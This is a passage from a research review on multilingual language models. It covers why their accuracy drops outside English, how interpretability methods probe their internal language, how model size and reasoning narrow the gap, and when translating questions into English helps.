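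Much larger models may behave differently. Gemini 2.0 Pro could repeat about two-thirds of its correct answers in other languages, although that figure counts whole answers and doesn't measure the value of each mention. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, including web pages that contain translations or mix languages, while Gaber and colleagues never trained the same model on both the English and Arabic versions of a document. Leading models are also fine-tuned, unlike the models in these experiments. Each result comes from a single training run, and none of the experiments included Chinese.

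A model can learn to link words across languages even when they share no tokens. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, including Chinese and Japanese, without deliberately adding translations, and repeatedly tested whether it could translate single words. At first it mostly copied words from the prompt, but after about 11 billion tokens of training it began to translate words that shared no tokens with their translations. By the end, it translated 32.1% of all the test words correctly.

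Körner and colleagues then combined the top and bottom layers of the final model with middle layers from earlier in training. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model translated 90% as well as the final one. The middle layers had apparently learned to connect the languages before the other layers could make full use of the connections.

This is evidence that the model links words across languages, but not that it links facts. A model can learn the Chinese word for "spice" and still be unable to recall in Chinese that Arqous is a spice. The small amount of translated text that happened to be in the training data may also have helped.

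### Better tokenizers, little change in transfer

A tokenizer can also put a language at a disadvantage by splitting its text into too many pieces. To test whether this explains poor transfer, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 models of about 1 billion parameters. Some learned only one language, while others learned English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Each tokenizer had about 64,000 tokens and covered 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages has more tokens for each and usually splits text into fewer pieces.

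Tokenizers covering fewer languages made the bilingual models' representations more alike across languages. The researchers checked whether a sentence's internal representation was closer to that of its translation than to that of any other sentence. In the English–German models, the first layer where at least 90% of sentences passed this check moved from layer 13 to layer 10.

Transfer hardly changed. Von Rad and colleagues measured it with the loss, the average error in predicting text, after a bilingual and a single-language model had read equal amounts of the language being tested:

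Transfer = 100 × (single-language loss − bilingual loss) / single-language loss

A positive value means that the second language helped. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and harmed Arabic and Chinese, with an average transfer of −0.55%. Adding any of the four languages harmed English. Transfer into English averaged −2.64%, meaning that the bilingual models' loss on English text was 2.64% higher on average. Changing the tokenizer moved each average by less than half a percentage point.

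This negative transfer can't easily explain why models do worse in other languages than in English, because on average it harmed English more. Gaber and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding Arabic slightly improved the prediction of English. Their Arabic text was a translation of educational English pages, which may have made it unusually helpful. The timing differed too, since von Rad and colleagues compared models before the final stage of training.

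The results of the two tokenizer experiments are compatible. A tokenizer that covers only English and Chinese splits Chinese more efficiently, but it still gives the two languages mostly separate tokens. Word-wise translation, by contrast, would give a Chinese word and its English translation the same token.

Von Rad and colleagues also looked for facts that the models store in the same place in both languages. They switched off the 100 neurons that contributed most to a correct answer in one language and measured the damage to the same answer in the other language. They divided that damage by the damage from switching off the other language's own top 100 neurons, after subtracting the effect of neurons for unrelated facts. A ratio of 1 would mean that switching off either set did equal damage.

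The ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic with the 419-language tokenizer, and 0.56 and 0.33 with the two-language tokenizers. It hardly improved for Chinese. The models therefore seem to store facts partly in shared neurons, and tokenization affects the amount of sharing. But the models may have read these real facts in both languages, so a shared neuron doesn't prove that a fact crossed from one language to the other.

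### How researchers read the middle layers

To study how a model answers, researchers look at its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A method called the logit lens applies this final step early, to the hidden state h of a middle layer:

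Token probabilities at a middle layer = softmax(W × h)

If English words rank highest in the middle layers while the model is writing Chinese, the hidden states in those layers are closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used the method on Meta's Llama-2 as the model translated, repeated or filled in single words. For each layer, the paper compared the probability of the correct Chinese token with that of its English equivalent.

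Schut and colleagues extended the method to whole sentences. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word showed up in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, the English equivalent showed up earlier for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, whose training covered 23 languages, including Chinese. In Aya and Llama, grammatical words rarely appeared in English first, unlike nouns and verbs.

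The researchers then tested whether these English-like states affect what a model writes. They used steering, which adds a list of numbers (a steering vector) to a hidden state. To make a model write about love, for example, they could add the difference between its hidden states for "love" and "hate":

New hidden state = old hidden state + γ × [h(love) − h(hate)]

Here γ sets the strength of the push. Vectors made from English text generally worked better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the word counts because it shows an effect on the output, but it doesn't prove that the model translates everything into English. English vectors may work better because the models learned English concepts more precisely.

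### Models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese

If models convert everything into their main training language, a model trained mostly on Chinese should use Chinese in its middle layers. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), using English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. In Llama-2 and Llama-3, the middle layers were closer to English even when the text was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, which the researchers classify as Chinese-dominant, they were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM, which had a more balanced training mixture, showed no clear preference.

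Japanese models allow a closer comparison because their developers published the share of each language in the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size on 166 words.

| Model | English in training (%) | Japanese in training (%) | Language of the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7 | 0.1 | English |
| Swallow | 10, in continued pretraining of Llama-2 | 90, in continued pretraining of Llama-2 | English and Japanese |
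| LLM-jp | 50 | 50 | Japanese for Japanese; mostly Japanese for Chinese and English for French |

LLM-jp's results suggest that a model can have more than one internal language and may favour the one closer to its output language. Swallow still used a lot of English internally after 100 billion tokens of mostly Japanese training, so continued pretraining did not erase the original model's reliance on English.

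The internal language may also affect the content of an answer. Zhong and colleagues asked a few questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favored answers typical of the culture of the internal language, and later layers shifted towards the culture of the output language. If the later layers fail to complete this shift, the model could give an American answer to a question about Japan. The test was too small to show how often this happens.

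Results for Alibaba's Qwen models are less consistent. *Getting More from Less* (2024) reports no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen3 shifted towards English earlier than two Japanese-adapted models did, though it also produced many Chinese tokens. That test covered only the first token of the reasoning and grouped Chinese with Japanese because the two languages share so many characters. The two studies used different Qwen versions and different tasks, so they can't show whether the Qwen family's internal language has changed.

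### When a model works outside English

Lower accuracy in Chinese could come from relying on English in the middle layers or from not relying on it enough. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found evidence for the latter. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions about reading, general knowledge and common sense. At intervals through each model, they compared the probability of the answer options in the question's language with that of the same options in English:

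Log ratio = log [p(options in the question's language) / p(options in English)]

A positive ratio means the hidden states are closer to the question's language than to English. In Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B, the ratio was negative in the middle layers, so the hidden states there were closer to English. In Gemma 27B, the ratio was positive from layer 22 onwards. The larger Qwen models also moved away from English.

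Qwen models scored lower in languages where the ratio was higher. Across languages, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy on a translated MMLU was −0.6 for the 3B model, −0.7 for the 7B and −0.5 for the 32B, though the last could be due to chance. On the commonsense test, the correlation was −0.9 for all three.

The correlations may partly come from how the method handles answers that span several tokens. The researchers give the model the earlier tokens before measuring the next. Characters in rare scripts often take several tokens, and once the model has the first, the rest may be easy to predict. This could raise the ratio in the languages a model knows least well. Körner and colleagues, who used a similar procedure, also warn that tokenization can bias it.

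Steering, which changes a model's hidden states as it answers, avoids this problem. Lim and colleagues took 50 questions from each dataset in both English and another language, and averaged the difference between the model's hidden states for the two versions. They then added that average to the hidden states while the model answered new questions. Steering Gemma 2B towards English made it more accurate, while steering it the other way made it much less accurate. The method helped larger models less, and in some tests it made Qwen 32B match its English answers more often but get fewer questions right.

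The small models evidently had knowledge or skills that they used better when their hidden states were closer to those for English. But the tests were mostly translations of questions first written in English, so pushing hidden states towards English might lower accuracy on questions about Chinese law or customs. Lim and colleagues warn that English-centred methods could reinforce cultural bias outside reasoning tasks.

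### Different methods disagree about the internal language

The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied the logit lens and other methods to the same hidden states, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One was a "tuned" lens, which learns a correction for each layer before decoding it. Another was a geometric method, which tests whether a hidden state resembles those the model produces for text in English, Chinese or another language.

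On questions in other languages, the logit lens gave more weight to English, while the tuned lens and the geometric method pointed more to the language of the question. The disagreement was especially clear in Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still showed a strong English signal in layers that the geometric method assigned to the question's language.

None of the methods is clearly best. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer, so it may detect the output language too early. The geometric method learns from examples of each language and could be detecting the script rather than the language. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different aspects of the processing, but had no correct answer to check them against. Figures such as Schut and colleagues' 55% for Llama therefore depend on the method as well as the model. The steering results don't have this weakness,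 because they measure changes in what a model writes.

### Three explanations of the drop

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what a model does between reading a question and answering it. It might convert the question into a shared, language-neutral concept space and look up the fact there. It might work through its main training language, in effect translating a Chinese question into English and the answer back into Chinese. Or it might process each language separately. These accounts lead to different predictions for an English-centred model answering in Chinese.

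| Account | General questions | Questions about China |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concept space | Some loss from reading and writing Chinese | The same loss, with no home-language effect |
| English pivot | Some loss from converting to English and back | At least as much loss, especially for things with no good English name |
| Separate processing | A loss where the model learned less from Chinese text | A gain where Chinese text covers the subject better |

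The home-language effect is difficult to explain if models store concepts in a space that every language can use equally, or if they always process other languages through English. Separate processing for each language explains the effect, and Gaber and colleagues' experiments suggest how this separation could arise in training. But complete separation can't explain why steering small models towards English helps them answer questions in other languages, or why large models can use many facts in languages where those facts are hardly documented.

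There is also good evidence that models share some of their processing across languages. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another, can change the language of the output and the concept it expresses independently. Schut and colleagues blended the hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch, without significantly reducing accuracy. Capital cities are among the best-documented facts in any language, so the result may not hold for obscure facts.

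A mixture of the accounts fits the evidence best. Models seem to share much of their general reasoning and their most common facts across languages, while less common facts stay more closely tied to the language of the text they came from. Asking in Chinese would then lower accuracy on general questions and raise it on some questions about China, often in the same model.

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes another possibility, that the shared concept space is itself biased toward English, without any translation, because most of the training text was English. The distinction affects how much accuracy drops, because translating into English would lose whatever English can't express, whereas a biased concept space could still represent a Chinese idea, though perhaps less precisely.

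Nobody has yet connected these internal readings to the drop in accuracy in Chinese-made models. Baichuan-2 is the clearest case of a model with Chinese in its middle layers, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether it answers general questions better in Chinese than in English. If it does, and if steering it towards Chinese also improves its answers to English questions, that would be good evidence that a model's internal language helps determine which language is dominant.

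## Do larger models and longer reasoning close the gap?

Larger models lose less accuracy outside English than smaller ones, and most models lose less when they reason before answering. Both effects are clear in mathematics. On a translated general exam, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, does almost as well in Chinese as in English. The evidence is more mixed for reading a passage in another language. It is weakest for recalling facts, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model can't retrieve.

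### Current scores on a translated exam

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on Global-MMLU, the translated exam that supplied the general questions for *The Masked Advantage*. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. The first two rows below come from the October 2025 version of *Multilingual support*, which used a different translation of the exam, so comparisons between old and new models are approximate.

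| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 90.9 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

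Haiku, the smallest line of Claude models, loses the most accuracy outside English in both generations. But Haiku 5.5 loses less in Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba than Opus 4, an older model from a larger line, so size is not the only cause, and newer training methods or data must also have helped.

Fable 5.2 loses less than half a percentage point in Chinese. The questions were first written in English, so that figure combines the language effect with any home-language effect. The loss is also smaller than the share of missing questions. Anthropic excluded up to 1.7% of the questions from each score because safety classifiers had blocked them or the model had not answered.

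The exam is now too easy to separate the strongest models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model averaged 94.0% across 42 languages, against 93.6% for Fable 5 and 92.5% for Opus 5. On MILU, an exam in ten Indian languages and English, the three scored 93.0%, 92.9% and 92.1%. The card gives only averages for these two tests, and an average over 42 languages can hide a large drop in one language.

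It is also somewhat unclear what a near-perfect Chinese score measures. Yeom and colleagues found major defects in up to 10 of 24 Chinese questions from another translation of the same exam. If Global-MMLU had defects at nearly the same rate, a model that relied only on the Chinese text should lose far more than 0.4%. Either its defects are much rarer, or they seldom make the right option hard to identify, or the model recognises the questions, whose English originals have been public since 2020. The figures also cover only one developer's models, none of them Chinese-made.

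### Size and reasoning in mathematics

Open models allow a better test, because researchers can compare several sizes from one family and switch reasoning on and off. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, using grade-school mathematics problems in 15 languages. They wrote 100 problem templates and used a program to generate 20 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Native speakers corrected the translations and adapted currencies and units. The team tested 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, counting a model twice if it was tested with reasoning both on and off.

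Alibaba's Qwen3 family gives the clearest comparison. The gap here is the English score minus the average of the other 14 languages, in points.

| Qwen3 model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 35.9 | 33.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 27.5 | 16.0 |
| 4 billion | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| 8 billion | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| 14 billion | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 32 billion | 5.6 | 4.7 |

In both columns, the gap shrinks as models get larger, and reasoning narrows it at every size. From 4 billion parameters upwards, turning reasoning on narrows the gap more than moving to the next model size. But reasoning uses more computing, and Enevoldsen and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computing, a larger model without reasoning often narrowed the gap more than a smaller one with it.

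Increasing size narrows the gap much less for a model trained almost entirely on English. OLMo 2 32B, whose pretraining text was about 90% English, had a gap of 32.7 points, compared with 5.8 for Google's somewhat smaller Gemma 3 27B.

#### Which languages benefit?

Enevoldsen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results, to separate the effects of model size, reasoning, the amount of web text in a language and its grammatical distance from English. It works in log-odds, the same scale as the ability scores in *The Masked Advantage*. The advantage of having more web text depends on the model:

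Effect of web text = 0.77 − 0.27 × S − 0.20 × T

S is the model's size, in standard deviations above the average, and T is 1 with reasoning and 0 without. The effect is the increase in the log-odds of a correct answer when one language has about seven times as much web text as another. For an average model, with about 7 billion parameters and no reasoning, the effect is 0.77, enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 68%. For a model with about 25 billion parameters that reasons, it is 0.77 − 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.30, which raises a 50% chance to only 57%.

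Part of this improvement is a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 97% in English has little room to improve there. When the analysis included only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, the benefit of size fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Too few models remained to repeat the check for reasoning.

Accuracy was also lower in languages whose grammar is more distant from that of English, and a larger model did not reduce this effect. Reasoning reduced it slightly in the main analysis but not in alternative ones. The effect matters for Chinese because its grammar is very unlike that of English, even though it has plenty of web text. Tokenizers also split the more distant languages into more pieces, so grammar itself may not be the cause.

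These factors predict well which languages are hard on average, explaining 92% of the variation between languages. But they explain only 23% of the variation specific to a particular model in a particular language, so a developer can't assume that a model is good at Chinese just because it is large and Chinese is a major language.

#### Twice as many mistakes in Chinese

The scores for individual models show how much of the Chinese gap has closed. The last column is the share of wrong answers in Chinese divided by the share in English.

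| Model | Reasoning | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Off | 55.6 | 18.4 | 37.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Off | 87.1 | 68.8 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Off | 92.1 | 83.0 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Off | 95.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | On | 97.5 | 94.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | On | 98.0 | 95.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | On | 98.0 | 97.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

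The gap falls from 37 points in the first row to 3 in the sixth, mostly because the models make fewer mistakes in every language. Throughout these rows, they make roughly twice as many mistakes in Chinese as in English. Only Qwen3.5 27B makes nearly the same number in both languages, with a remaining gap of about 14 answers out of 2,000.

All five Qwen models in the table do better in English, although a Chinese company made them. The problems need almost no local knowledge, so this is evidence that English is the models' dominant language, at least in mathematics. But the problems were first written in English, and some of the errors may not be mathematical, because answers not in the requested format counted as wrong. Across all the models, compliance with the format ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi.

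Misreading the question explains only part of the gap. The team checked whether each response contained the numbers from the problem, the correct intermediate results and the correct final answer. The advantage of languages with more web text was 0.32 for the problem's numbers, 0.45 for the intermediate results and 0.77 for the final answer. Models often picked out the right numbers but made mistakes later.

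In grade-school mathematics, the gap between Chinese and English has almost disappeared in the best open models. The corrected MGSM scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the same for leading closed models. The gap can reappear on harder problems. In *XLGoBench*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25 points lower in Chinese than in English on ranking puzzles.

### School questions in 43 languages

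*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tests both reading and mathematics, using questions from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. It has 14 reading questions and 11 mathematics questions in 43 languages. Each question comes in an official human translation and a Google Translate version. Each model answered every question five times at each reasoning setting.

On the official translations, GPT-5.1 averaged 78.9% without reasoning, 93.7% with low reasoning effort and 95.7% with high effort. Most of the gain came with low effort, and the last two points took more than six times as many output tokens as low effort used.

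Reasoning raised scores in every language but only slightly narrowed the gap between GPT-5.1's best and worst languages, from 11.2 points without reasoning to 9.6 with high effort. English was not the best language in either case. Without reasoning, the model scored 76.8% in English and did better in 29 of the other 42 languages. Its Chinese score was 73.6%. With high effort, it scored 96.8% in both English and Chinese.

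The test is too small to show that reasoning closed a three-point gap. It has only 25 questions, so a wrong answer to one question on all five attempts lowers a model's score by four points. At high effort, GPT-5.1 scored 99.2% in Georgian and 90.4% in Spanish, which is unlikely to reflect its relative ability in the two languages.

Much of the test is also too easy. Averaged over all settings, the Claude models answered more than 99% of the easy and medium questions correctly and 80% of the hardest ones. The hardest group has only nine questions, so almost all of Claude's differences between languages come from them.

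The Claude results are weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning because Sapenov and Savelka used Claude Opus 4.5 for the settings with reasoning and the smaller Haiku 4.5 for the setting without. They also instructed Claude to write out its reasoning, so Haiku, unlike GPT-5.1, did not answer directly. Haiku scored 94.4% in Chinese, its best language, and 90.4% in English. Opus, at high effort, scored 96.8% in Chinese and 100% in English. Each model's gap between the two languages is equivalent to about one question.

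Google's translations did not lower average accuracy in any of the ten combinations of model and setting. That is surprising given the large translation effects in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, but PISA questions are clearly written and multiple-choice, while *GAIA* tasks need an exact answer that machine translation can easily corrupt.

Longer reasoning can also be a sign of difficulty. Averaged over all settings, the Claude models cost 2.2 times as much to run in Thai as in English and were 5.1 points less accurate. Some of the extra cost comes from the tokenizer, which splits Thai into more pieces. Both GPT and Claude tended to be less accurate in the languages that cost more to run.

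### Changing only the language of the passage

When the question, passage and answer all change language, any of them could cause a drop in accuracy. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) changed only the passage's language. Five models from different laboratories read professionally translated articles in 18 languages and always answered in English. The main analysis used 150 articles and open-ended questions that require inference or interpretation.

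The researchers scored each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer in English:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. The average score was 0.456 for passages in English and 0.395 for passages in Portuguese, a gap of 0.061. The average gap across the other 16 languages was 0.077, about 17% of the English score.

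The study also reports a "net gap" of 0.016, which is easy to misread as the loss relative to English. It is the extra loss relative to Portuguese:

Net gap = 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.016

Even Portuguese, which has a great deal of text online, shows about four-fifths of the average loss. Languages with fewer digital resources generally had larger gaps (a correlation of −0.59), but there were exceptions, such as Swahili, which had a smaller gap than Portuguese. The 16 languages do not include Chinese.

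The scoring method may explain part of the Portuguese loss. A model reading an English passage can copy its wording, which the reference answer is likely to share, while a model reading Portuguese has to choose its own English words. If the reference is "the farmers sold their land" and the model writes "the peasants sold their fields", three of the five words match and the score is 0.6, even though the meaning is almost the same. The gap was largest on questions that ask for information stated directly in the text, where copying would help most.

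Human judgments suggest that some of the loss is real. In blind comparisons where the judges had a preference, they chose the answer from the higher-resource language 61.6% of the time. But the judges agreed poorly with one another when rating individual answers, and the automatic scores correlated only weakly with their ratings (0.23).

A comparison with native speakers is stronger evidence of a reading problem. Moskvina and colleagues gave their short comprehension problems to native speakers as well as models, and the native speakers scored between 94% and 98% in all 12 languages.

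| | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Japanese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 89 | 59 |
| Grok-3 | 91 | 86 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 73 | 51 |

Bad translation can't explain the models' low scores in Japanese, because Japanese speakers found the same problems easy. GPT-4o did better in Chinese than in English, and Grok-3 did the reverse. These are all older models, and neither study compared different sizes of one model or the same model with and without reasoning. The studies show that models have lost accuracy when reading other languages, but not whether larger models or longer reasoning would fix it.

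### Combining documents in two languages

Some questions require a model to connect facts from several documents. One example in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) is which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The actress's name, Shirley Temple, is in an English document, and her post, chief of protocol, is in a French one.

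The researchers translated such questions and documents from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They discarded any question that the models could answer without all the documents, so remembered facts should not affect the results. They then scored four models' answers by shared words, this time on a scale of 0 to 100.

The average score fell by 0.83 points when the first document was in a different language from the question, and by 8.49 points when the second document, which contains the answer, was. One likely reason is that the model can match a name in the first document without translating much, but has to translate the answer in the second document into the language of the question. Some wrong answers to Chinese questions were in the wrong language, but factual errors and imprecise answers were more common.

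The loss from changing the second document ranged from 2.79 points for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model, to 13.43 for Aya Expanse 8B. This is consistent with larger models losing less, but the other three models all have 8 billion parameters, and each of the four comes from a different developer.

Gemma 3 27B scored lower on Chinese questions when the documents were also in Chinese. It scored 32.3 when both documents were in Chinese and 40.3 when neither was. English questions showed the opposite pattern, with a score of 56.1 when both documents were in English and 48.2 when neither was. The dominant-language account predicts this for a model that reads Chinese less well than the other languages. Word-matching scores are hard to compare between English and Chinese, but 32.3 and 40.3 are both scores on Chinese questions.

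The loss was larger on questions that required more steps. Replacing at least one English document with a translation lowered Gemma's score on English questions by 5.3 points when the question required two documents and by 9.6 points when it required four.

Asking the model to think step by step only partly solved the problem. On questions the model had failed despite answering each part correctly, giving it the parts as separate questions raised its average score from 7.2 to 39.8. Some of that rise would probably occur on any second attempt, because the researchers selected questions the model had just failed. Still, the result suggests that a model can understand both documents and fail to combine them.

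### Which language should the model reason in?

Reasoning might narrow the gap because it lets a model restate a question in a language it knows better. For example, Sapenov and Savelka found that Claude, given a question in Kazakh, reasoned in Russian on one attempt and in Kazakh on another, with identical settings. Given a question in Icelandic, it reasoned once in English and once in Icelandic. The researchers noticed the Russian only because one of them reads both Kazakh and Russian.

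These examples don't show that switching helps, because the answers came out the same. In experiments that control the reasoning language, models generally do better when they reason in English. The models in *Language Matters* did better even on Chinese questions when their reasoning began in English. Qi and colleagues (2025, cited by Sapenov and Savelka) also found that making a model reason in the user's language lowers accuracy.

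In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Chinese-made models did about equally well whether they reasoned in Chinese or English, while Western models did much worse in Chinese. Forcing a model to reason in English therefore seems useful only when English is clearly its stronger language. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the penalty for reasoning in Chinese may be smaller now.

### Recalling facts

Reasoning helps a model use information it already has, but may not help it find a fact it learned in another language. In Goldman and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Flash had little trouble across languages when given the relevant passage, but much more when it had to rely on memory.

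Larger models transfer more facts between languages. In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Pro repeated 65% of its correct answers in other languages, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B repeated about 41%. Some of the remaining loss comes from answers that vary between attempts, and larger models may also reduce this variation.

There is less evidence that reasoning solves the problem. All five models in Bandarkar and colleagues' study were reasoning models, and they were still 12 to 13 points less likely to recall a fact when the question used a different script from the source. But in mathematics, Enevoldsen and colleagues found no separate effect of script after controlling for the other differences between languages. An unfamiliar spelling of a person's name matters a great deal when the model has to remember who that person is, but hardly at all when the name just appears in an arithmetic problem.

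More capable models can even show a clearer gap between languages on facts about a particular place. The leading models in *The Masked Advantage* did, answering most local questions better in the local language.

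## What reduces the loss?

Translating a question into English improves accuracy a great deal for languages that a model handles poorly, such as Yoruba. For Chinese, it makes almost no difference on general questions and often lowers accuracy on questions about local topics. Developers can do more by training a model on problems in Chinese, which usually improves its accuracy in English too. But in one large study, this kind of training made some models much worse at hard mathematics.

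Some remedies make up for a model's weak skill in a language, so that it reads or reasons better. Others give the model access to facts it learned in another language. There is much more evidence for the first kind.

### When does translating a question pay?

Suppose a user translates each question into the model's dominant language before asking it. If the model misses every mistranslated question, translating pays when:

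Share translated faithfully × accuracy in the dominant language > accuracy in the original language

Suppose a model scores 72% in Chinese and 80% in English on general questions, and a translator preserves the meaning of 95% of the questions. Translating them into English then gives 0.95 × 80 = 76%, which beats 72%. On questions about local matters, the same model might still score 72% in Chinese but only 70% in English. Translation would then give 0.95 × 70 = 66.5%, and even perfect translation would give only 70%, so asking in Chinese is better.

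Translation into English breaks even when its reliability equals the model's accuracy in Chinese divided by its accuracy in English, which is 72 / 80 = 90% for the general questions. A user who also wants the answer in Chinese needs a second translation. If each translation is 95% reliable, accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.95 × 80% = 72.2%, which removes nearly all the benefit. For multiple-choice questions, this calculation slightly overstates the translation quality needed, because a model can guess the right answer to a mistranslated question.

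Translation into English lets the model use its stronger English and the facts it can reach in English, but it loses any easier access to facts it learned in Chinese. Translation doesn't improve the model's Chinese, and it doesn't reduce accuracy in the dominant language, since the model doesn't change.

### Translation in older and newer models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, compared ways of asking questions in 24 languages on six standard tests. The models are now old, but the results explain why translation became common advice. In less-documented languages, GPT-3.5 averaged 41.8 when it reasoned in the original language and 59.0 when Google Translate first translated the question into English. Llama-2-70B rose from 28.8 to 54.4.

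Two Chinese-made models gained much less from translation. On mathematics questions in Chinese, Qwen1.5-72B scored 83.2% when it reasoned in Chinese and 81.6% after translation, while Yi-34B's score rose from 65.2% to 71.2% with translation. The choice of translator mattered more than the language. Qwen's score fell to 58.8% when the open translation model NLLB replaced Google Translate.

A simpler option is to leave the question in Chinese and write only the instructions in English. This raised Qwen's average over the six tests from 62.9 to 65.4, but the whole gain came from one test, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen did slightly worse on three of the other five.

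Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on the translated exam Global-MMLU.

| Language | Asked in that language (%) | Translated into English first (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | −0.4 |
| Hindi | 83.1 | 84.4 | +1.3 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | +7.5 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | +22.6 |
| Korean | 36.1 | 84.8 | +48.7 |

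The test favours translation, because the questions were originally in English and translating them back restores some of the original wording. Even so, translation did not improve accuracy in Chinese. The Korean result is probably due to a fault in the prompt or the scoring. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had too little Korean in its training data, but it scored 79.9% in Bengali, which has far less text online than Korean.

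The two methods have the same average on Chinese but get some different questions right. At least one method succeeded on 90.5% of the Chinese questions, about four points more than either alone, though part of that difference comes from having two attempts. Wu and colleagues trained a small program to choose between the two answers, and it reached 86.8%, which is little improvement for generating every answer twice. Asking the model to decide whether to translate worked less well, on average, than always translating.

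### Local questions and translation back

Translating local questions into English often lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues gave the same Qwen and Yi models real school exam questions on language and social science, and both models scored lower when the Chinese questions were translated into English. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of tasks set in particular cultures, accuracy was 36.4% with English translations and about 44.5% with the original wording. A better translator could recover some of those eight points if the translations lost important details, but by the rule, it would not help if the model knows the local facts better in the local language.

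Requests from real users contain more local content than standard tests do. Liu and colleagues took up to 100 requests per language from a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o classified between 30% and 74% of them, depending on the language, as needing cultural knowledge. GPT-4o also compared models' answers to the original and translated requests. GPT-3.5 did better with the original requests in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, while Llama-2 did better with the translated requests in every language.

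In these comparisons, answers to translated requests had to be translated back into the user's language, and this second translation could also introduce errors. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested this round trip in Kazakh and Mongolian. Eight models answered 50 questions either directly or by translating the question into English, answering in English and translating the answer back. The scores combine accuracy, fluency and completeness.

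| Models | English | Kazakh, direct → round trip | Mongolian, direct → round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-first (five, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) | 92.2 | 88.2 → 87.1 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| Bilingual (Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2) | 91.2 | 79.2 → 81.3 | 75.3 → 79.7 |

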